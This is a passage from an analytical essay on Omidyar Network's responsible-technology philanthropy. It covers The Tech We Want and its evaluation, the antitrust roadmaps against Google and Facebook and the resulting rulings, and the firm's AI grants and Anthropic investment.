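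### The Luminaries and their fund

The 15 partners, whom Omidyar Network called Luminaries, were to write a collective vision for ethical technology during 2022 and 2023, in response to the gap that Drinkwater and Williams had identified. Omidyar Network had already funded organisations led by Ehmke, Pao, Pariser, Van Noppen, Zepeda and Xiaowei Wang of Logic School, and Ozoma had advised the firm. Others were new to the firm, including Jessica Mason of Start.coop, which trains founders of cooperatives, and Jasmine Sun of Reboot, a publication for young technologists.

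Choosing familiar people meant they could start work quickly and the firm knew what they could do. But this approach was less suited to finding a vision that the wider industry might accept. None of the 15 held a senior job at one of the dominant technology companies, and a group that already agrees on most things can develop a common language without persuading anyone else to use it.

The Luminaries also had the Luminary Infrastructure Fund, which took donations through the website Open Collective. In May 2023, Jenifer Daniels, herself a Luminary, announced the first recipients, all of them Luminary projects, in *First project funded!* (Daniels, 2023). To qualify, a project had to meet an organisation's need, help the wider network thrive or test a "hunch" that deserved more research.

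The first money paid for shared legal, fundraising and public relations help, the design of a financial trust, and a formal exchange of knowledge between generations. Daniels did not give amounts. Shared services are a sensible choice for small nonprofits, which often need a lawyer for a few days a year and cannot afford to employ one. But the criteria were so broad that almost any project would have met one of them, and people inside the group appear to have chosen among their colleagues' proposals. Some funders deliberately let grantees choose projects this way to give them more control, but it works best when outsiders can see how much each project received and what it achieved.

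### What the evaluators found

Omidyar Network commissioned Intention 2 Impact to evaluate the initiative between autumn 2024 and March 2025. The consultants reviewed strategy documents and existing data, traced how the programme had changed direction, and interviewed grantees, partner organisations and staff. They then asked participants to help interpret the findings, according to Intention 2 Impact's *Evaluation and Learning about Funding Collective Action for Responsible Technology*.

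They drew three main lessons for funders, which they set out in Intention 2 Impact's *I2I’s Heart-2-Heart on Responsible Tech @ SXSW*, a newsletter from March 2025:

- pay for the people, networks and governance that keep a movement going, as well as for new products;
- support independent media and storytelling that challenge slogans such as "move fast and break things";
- "think in decades, not grant cycles", with long-term, flexible money and more cooperation between donors.

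These methods are good for learning how a programme worked and where it struggled, but poor for finding out whether it changed the technology industry. The consultants have published no measured effect on the industry. Almost everyone they interviewed had paid for the work, run it, received money from it or worked alongside it. Grantees can be expected to favour longer and more flexible grants. They may be right, but a sceptical funder would want a comparison with organisations that had not received such grants. The consultants list new metrics for future strategy among their results, which suggests that the initiative lacked good ones for most of its life.

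### The initiative in 2026

The Tech We Want has continued past 2024, the end date its evaluators give. Williams, now a director at Omidyar Network, still runs it, and the firm describes it as an "incubated initiative". It now does more convening and cultural work. Its staff held four events on film, fiction and technology at the 2025 Sundance Film Festival. According to The Tech We Want's *Shaping Tech Imagination, One Story at a Time*, the events drew over 150 participants and reached more than 1,000 other people through invitations and visibility.

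Its main event is The Light House, a free annual gathering in Austin, Texas, which drew nearly 2,000 people in 2025. The theme for March 2026 was "Love Is Our LLM", according to The Tech We Want's *The Light House 2026* (2026). Sessions included one on whether AI can be ethical and another on combining venture capital, philanthropy, public funds and community investment. Organisers planned to take the event to Birmingham, Philadelphia, Washington, Oakland and Martha's Vineyard later in the year, according to ImpactAlpha's *SXSW showcases the power of human agency in the robot future*. The attendance shows that many people want to talk about alternatives, but it is little evidence of whether they then build or finance any.

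Zebras Unite, for its part, was still enrolling member-owners in July 2026.

### Can small grants compete with venture capital?

Williams wants to end the technology industry's dependence on venture capitalists, according to *A Healthier Future in tech?*, System Catalysts' summary of a podcast interview. The obvious objection is that venture capitalists have far more money. Around the time of the zebra manifesto, ImpactAlpha put the venture capital market at $127 billion and impact investing, which seeks social benefit as well as profit, at $15 billion a year. At $2 million a year, The Tech We Want would have had about one dollar for every $60,000 of venture capital.

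Its supporters can reply that it never tried to match that spending. The zebra founders argue that venture capital suits only a tiny fraction of companies, so an alternative has plenty of room to grow without beating it. Grants can also pay for things that no single investor would buy, such as a model legal structure that thousands of founders can copy. For this reason, Zebras Unite set out to build networks through which many lenders and investors could finance zebra companies, rather than raise its own fund. With Kauffman Foundation support, it has also explored "exit to community", in which the people who rely on a startup come to own it.

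That is a good answer for a small software company that can live on its customers' payments, but a weak one for a social network, which is of little use until many people have joined, or for an advanced AI model, which is very expensive to train before it earns anything. Social networks and advanced AI were also the products that worried Omidyar Network most. Many successful zebras could operate alongside the largest platforms for decades without taking many of their users.

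The evaluators' recommendation of patient funding addresses a different weakness. An organisation that has to reapply for money every year or two will avoid slow work such as writing bylaws or building trust between members, and the delays at Zebras Unite show how slow that work can be. Longer grants would help, but they would not close the gap in scale, and without agreed milestones a funder may take many years to notice that a project is making no progress. The best version of the recommendation would combine long commitments with published measures of progress, such as how many companies had adopted a new ownership structure, how much outside money they had raised, and whether they were still in business five years later.

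Larger foundations also see a need for money from other sources. The Ford Foundation's *Why Impact Investing Needs to Prioritize Public Interest Technology* argues that supporting civil society is not enough and that private capital has to help build alternative companies. Omidyar Network is more doubtful about how much private capital would achieve. In line with its 2018 review, it holds that investments and innovations "at scale alone are not sufficient to change systems", and that society has to govern digital technology deliberately.

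## Antitrust work and AI governance

Drinkwater thought tech workers would need help from governments, but her colleagues led Omidyar Network's work on law. In 2020 they published a general argument for curbing the largest platforms, and then detailed outlines of how US authorities might sue Google and Facebook. After she left, the firm focused on AI, and in 2024 it bought shares in Anthropic.

### Unchecked Power

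The general argument appeared that February in Omidyar Network's *Unchecked Power* (2020). The paper has no named author, but two of Drinkwater's colleagues, Deb and Rossi, presented it to the public in *Omidyar Network shares its point of view*. *Unchecked Power* traces disinformation, surveillance, addictive products and weak competition all to the power of a few platforms that nobody effectively checks. That power comes from the data they hold and from network effects, which make a service more useful, and so harder to leave, as more people join.

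The paper's most useful argument is against relying on any single remedy. If a court broke up Facebook while the US had no strict privacy law, the smaller companies might compete by collecting more data. A privacy law alone could entrench the giants, presumably because they already hold data that newcomers could no longer gather. Omidyar Network therefore wanted several measures at once, including privacy law, antitrust action, a permanent regulator and interoperability, which would let users of a new service communicate with people on an old one. The reasoning is sound, but legislatures and courts seldom deliver several reforms together.

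The paper accuses technology companies of suppressing their own workers' movements, but its proposals rely mainly on lawmakers, regulators and advocacy groups. Deb and Rossi announced support for nine advocacy groups, including Color of Change, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. Three were "action funds", the campaigning arms of nonprofits. The firm had also backed the Anti-Monopoly Fund, led by the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, and an antitrust project at Yale led by the economist Fiona Scott Morton.

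### The roadmap for a case against Google

In their essay at the start of 2021, Drinkwater and Williams wrote that Omidyar Network had been "proud to provide a roadmap" for the US Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and dozens of state attorneys general to bring antitrust cases. The firm had published two roadmaps, one on Google and one on Facebook. Scott Morton wrote both with David Dinielli, a lawyer who had worked on antitrust cases at the Justice Department. Dinielli was a senior adviser on the firm's beneficial technology team. Drinkwater's job title at the time also included "beneficial technology", but she did not write either roadmap.

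*Roadmap for a Digital Advertising Monopolization Case Against Google* (Scott Morton and Dinielli, 2020) is about the advertisements that appear beside articles on ordinary websites. When a reader opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the empty space for sale. Software called a demand-side platform bids on behalf of advertisers, and an exchange runs the auction. Google had products at every stage. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated Google's share at over 90% of publisher ad servers, 40–60% of exchanges and 50–70% of demand-side platforms.

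Scott Morton and Dinielli argued that Google had built this position on its control of about 90% of search advertising. Advertisers who opened an account to buy search ads were signed up by default for display ads on other websites. Google also sold YouTube ad space only through its own buying tools. Many advertisers preferred a single tool, so they chose Google's, and publishers needed Google's ad server to reach them. Google bought companies to fill gaps in the chain, starting with the ad server DoubleClick in 2007, and limited how well its products worked with rivals' products.

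One example shows how Google could profit from running the whole chain. Suppose several advertisers compete inside Google's buying tool, and the second-highest bid, $10, sets the winner's price. Google then enters the winner in an outside auction, where the next-best bid is $5. The publisher receives $5, the advertiser pays $10, and Google keeps the difference. Neither the publisher nor the advertiser can see the other's price. Scott Morton and Dinielli described this as a past practice that the British authority was still investigating.

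Scott Morton and Dinielli also cited the authority's estimate that Google kept about 40% of what advertisers spent through its tools. In 2018 the company earned a return of more than 40% on its capital, while its cost of capital was an estimated 9%. In a competitive market, a rival should have been able to offer a lower price. They argued that rivals could not, partly because Google kept its fees secret, which made it hard for anyone to prove that they were cheaper.

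Much of this evidence was British, and Scott Morton and Dinielli said they assumed that the US market would look similar. They listed twenty suspect practices and accepted that a full investigation might find good reasons for some. They also thought it likely that Google had received some of the 15% of spending that British advertisers had been unable to trace, but this inference was weak because the study covered other companies too.

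They also had to address a 2018 Supreme Court ruling in favour of American Express. They read it to mean that conduct in a market connecting two groups of customers is illegal only if it harms competition on both sides. They argued that Google had harmed competition among publishers, advertisers and the companies between them. They did not recommend a remedy, but said the usual ones were available, from data sharing to forcing a company to sell part of its business.

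### What the courts decided about Google

The Justice Department brought its advertising technology case against Google in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. The ruling supported a large part of the roadmap's argument. However, the first of the roadmap's twenty practices was Google's series of acquisitions, and Brinkema held that the government had failed to show that buying DoubleClick and the exchange company Admeld was anticompetitive (Sisco and Nylen, 2025, *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

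The government and 17 states then asked Brinkema to make Google sell both its exchange and its publisher ad server. She refused in September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she thought a break-up would be too complex, doubted there was a buyer, and considered that AI might disrupt the market anyway. She instead imposed rules on Google for six years. Its ad server must work as well with rival exchanges as with Google's own, and share real-time data with them. Google's most popular ad-buying tool may not favour the company's other products unless that serves the advertiser's goals.

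Montoya calls these rules a good first step but thinks they are too weak. The government had asked for 15 years, and Brinkema rejected nearly all its proposals to stop Google from retaliating against customers. There was also evidence that when customers objected to one of Google's policies, the company dropped it and found another way to favour itself. This is a strong argument for a break-up, since rules about conduct work best when a company has no incentive to get around them. The Justice Department welcomed the rules but left open an appeal over the break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

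A separate case is about how Google kept its lead in search, mainly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly but later declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

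### The Facebook roadmap and the Meta ruling

The second paper, *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Scott Morton and Dinielli, 2020), came out in June 2020. Deb and Rossi summarised its three main accusations in *How Facebook gained immense power and harmed consumers, competition, and innovation*. The first was that Facebook had bought potential rivals, using data from Onavo, an analytics company it owned, to see which apps were becoming popular. The second was that it had cut competitors off from its network, including the video app Vine after Twitter bought it. The third was about privacy. If users cannot tell how much data Facebook collects, a rival that collects less has trouble using that as a selling point.

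The FTC and more than 40 state attorneys general sued Facebook, now Meta, that December. The outcome was very different from that of the advertising case against Google. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that buying Instagram and WhatsApp had given Meta an illegal monopoly, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025).

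The case depended on which companies Meta competed with. The FTC had defined a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* reports that Boasberg thought such a market might have existed in 2020, or when Facebook bought the two companies, but no longer did. Users' feeds had moved from friends' posts to short videos chosen by AI, so Meta now competed directly with TikTok and YouTube. In October 2026 the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

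The result favours *An Analysis of the “Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook”*, a critique which argued that the facts fitted a highly innovative market just as well as a monopoly, and that a case was unlikely to succeed. But Boasberg's remarks about 2020 leave open the possibility that the roadmap described the market correctly when it appeared. The FTC's case took almost five years to reach a ruling, and the market changed in that time. Such delay is a serious weakness of antitrust law as a way to hold technology companies accountable.

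The three decisions on remedies and mergers also show how hard it is to go beyond rules about conduct. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported in September 2026 that US authorities had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

### How much credit do the roadmaps deserve?

It is hard to show that the roadmaps caused any of these cases. US authorities were already investigating Google when the first paper came out, and Omidyar Network's *Antitrust Experts Raise New Concerns about Google’s Digital Advertising Dominance* (2020) urged the Justice Department to move faster. When the FTC sued Facebook, Omidyar Network's *FTC v Facebook* (2020) noted that the lawsuit followed the organization's own paper and made similar accusations about acquisitions, which suggests agreement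 but not necessarily influence.

The papers' clearest contribution was to turn a British regulator's findings into public arguments under US law. Dinielli, for example, cited the Google paper in Senate testimony. Public Knowledge endorsed the Facebook paper, but it had worked on the project and received money from Omidyar Network, so its endorsement was hardly independent. Omidyar Network paid for much of the expertise on its side of the debate. This is a normal way to build a policy movement, but it makes it easy to mistake agreement within a funder's network for a wider consensus.

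### AI in Drinkwater's essays

AI plays a small part in Drinkwater's essays. She and Aniyia Williams listed "bias in AI" among the subjects the Ethical Explorer cards could help product teams discuss. In the union essay that same month, she and Tracy Williams wrote that Timnit Gebru's departure from Google had spurred organising. Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute about a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation.

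In these essays, Drinkwater and her co-authors treat AI as one example of the power companies have over their products and staff, and they do not propose laws or institutions to govern AI. The Gebru case supports their call for protection against retaliation, but it fits less well with the idea that companies depend on skilled staff, because Google let Gebru go even though she was a prominent expert in a field where experts were scarce.

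### From responsible technology to AI

Omidyar Network later gave AI much more attention and asked more of governments. Its 2022 paper *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future*, which Kubzansky introduced, called for action on algorithmic bias in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. The firm wanted regulators to be able to inspect important systems, and governments to use their buying power to reward ethical products. It also listed Coworker and the Trust and Safety Professional Association, both of which Drinkwater's team had supported, among the groups that could uphold standards.

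Generative AI made the subject more urgent. According to a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay on the firm's position, policymakers regretted not setting rules for social media at the start. Omidyar Network's *Responsible Technology* states that regulation and innovation "can and must co-exist", that rules should adapt as the technology changes, and that workers should share in any productivity gains. These principles are sensible but too general to settle difficult questions, such as what a developer must prove before releasing a model.

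The strategy Omidyar Network (2024) announced in July was more concrete. The firm would stop treating the economy and belonging as separate programmes and focus on technology, mainly in the US. It would work on policy, markets, culture and the technology itself, and would again invest in technology companies with promising ideas or forms of governance. It set aside a quarter of its 2025 programme budget for unrestricted grants to organisations it would no longer support. These grants give the organisations some time to find other funders, though relying on one funder remains a risk.

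Worker power remained part of the plan. Drinkwater had mostly hoped that technology workers would restrain their employers, while the 2024 strategy also aims to give workers a say in any industry where employers introduce AI. A hospital or a film studio may be easier to influence than an AI developer, but its staff can decide only how to use the technology, not how to build it.

By the end of that year the firm's AI work had become quite varied, according to Omidyar Network's *Three important lessons we’re applying to our new tech-focused strategy* (2024). Examples include:

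- support for historically Black colleges and universities, including Howard, Morehouse and Spelman, some of which study AI ethics and biased data;
- a partnership in the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives US researchers access to computing power, data and models;
- a free course on AI governance for investors, executives and board members, designed with pension funds, Stanford Law School and others;
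- a joint $25 million commitment with the Kapor Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation to organisations that put equity at the centre of generative AI.

The research pilot is perhaps the most clearly connected to the concerns in *Unchecked Power*, because academics who depend on a company for computing power may find it harder to examine that company's products. A public source gives them an alternative. Omidyar Network also belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that opened a $10 million call for proposals in September 2026.

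Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela (2025) describe early lessons from the firm's generative AI grants in *Philanthropy as Risk Capital*, an article in The Foundation Review. They argue that foundations can take risks on AI projects that others avoid, but that isolated grants will achieve little unless funders share what they learn. They drew on the new AI grants, conversations with 29 outside stakeholders and the evaluation of The Tech We Want, and they repeat that evaluation's advice on networks and storytelling. Like the evaluation, the article cannot show whether the grants have changed any product.

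### The investment in Anthropic

In spring 2024 Omidyar Network led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The firm, led by chief executive Kubzansky, praised Anthropic's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety. It said the group was using "constructivist" investing to help Anthropic keep its social commitments. The term suggests working with management rather than campaigning against it. The firm's December 2024 account of the deal did not give the price or the size of the stake.

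There is a reasonable case for the investment. Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams had argued that executives put profit first because they answer to shareholders, so adding shareholders with other priorities makes sense. If funders concerned about safety refuse to invest, AI companies will have to raise all their money from investors who may care less about safety. In *Unchecked Power*, the firm had also criticised share structures that let companies raise money while avoiding shareholder oversight.

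The objection is that Omidyar Network now stands to gain financially from the success of Anthropic, which its grantees may need to criticise. It also funds work on AI policy, and new rules could raise or lower the value of Anthropic and its competitors. Omidyar Network itself warned in *Unchecked Power* that money from technology companies had made some nonprofits and researchers less willing to speak out. Although Omidyar Network is only an investor in such a company, its grants could have a similar effect. A small nonprofit hoping to renew its grant might hesitate to attack Anthropic, even if nobody at Omidyar Network had asked it to hold back.

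It is also unclear how much influence the investment gives Omidyar Network. The trust overseeing some board seats, which Omidyar Network welcomed as a buffer against investors, also limits how much pressure the firm and its partners can apply. Without votes or special rights to information, they would have to rely on persuasion.

The potential conflict is therefore easier to identify than the benefit. Omidyar Network could strengthen its case by publishing the size of the stake, keeping the people who manage it away from decisions about AI policy grants, reporting what it has asked Anthropic to change, and saying in advance what conduct would lead it to sell.
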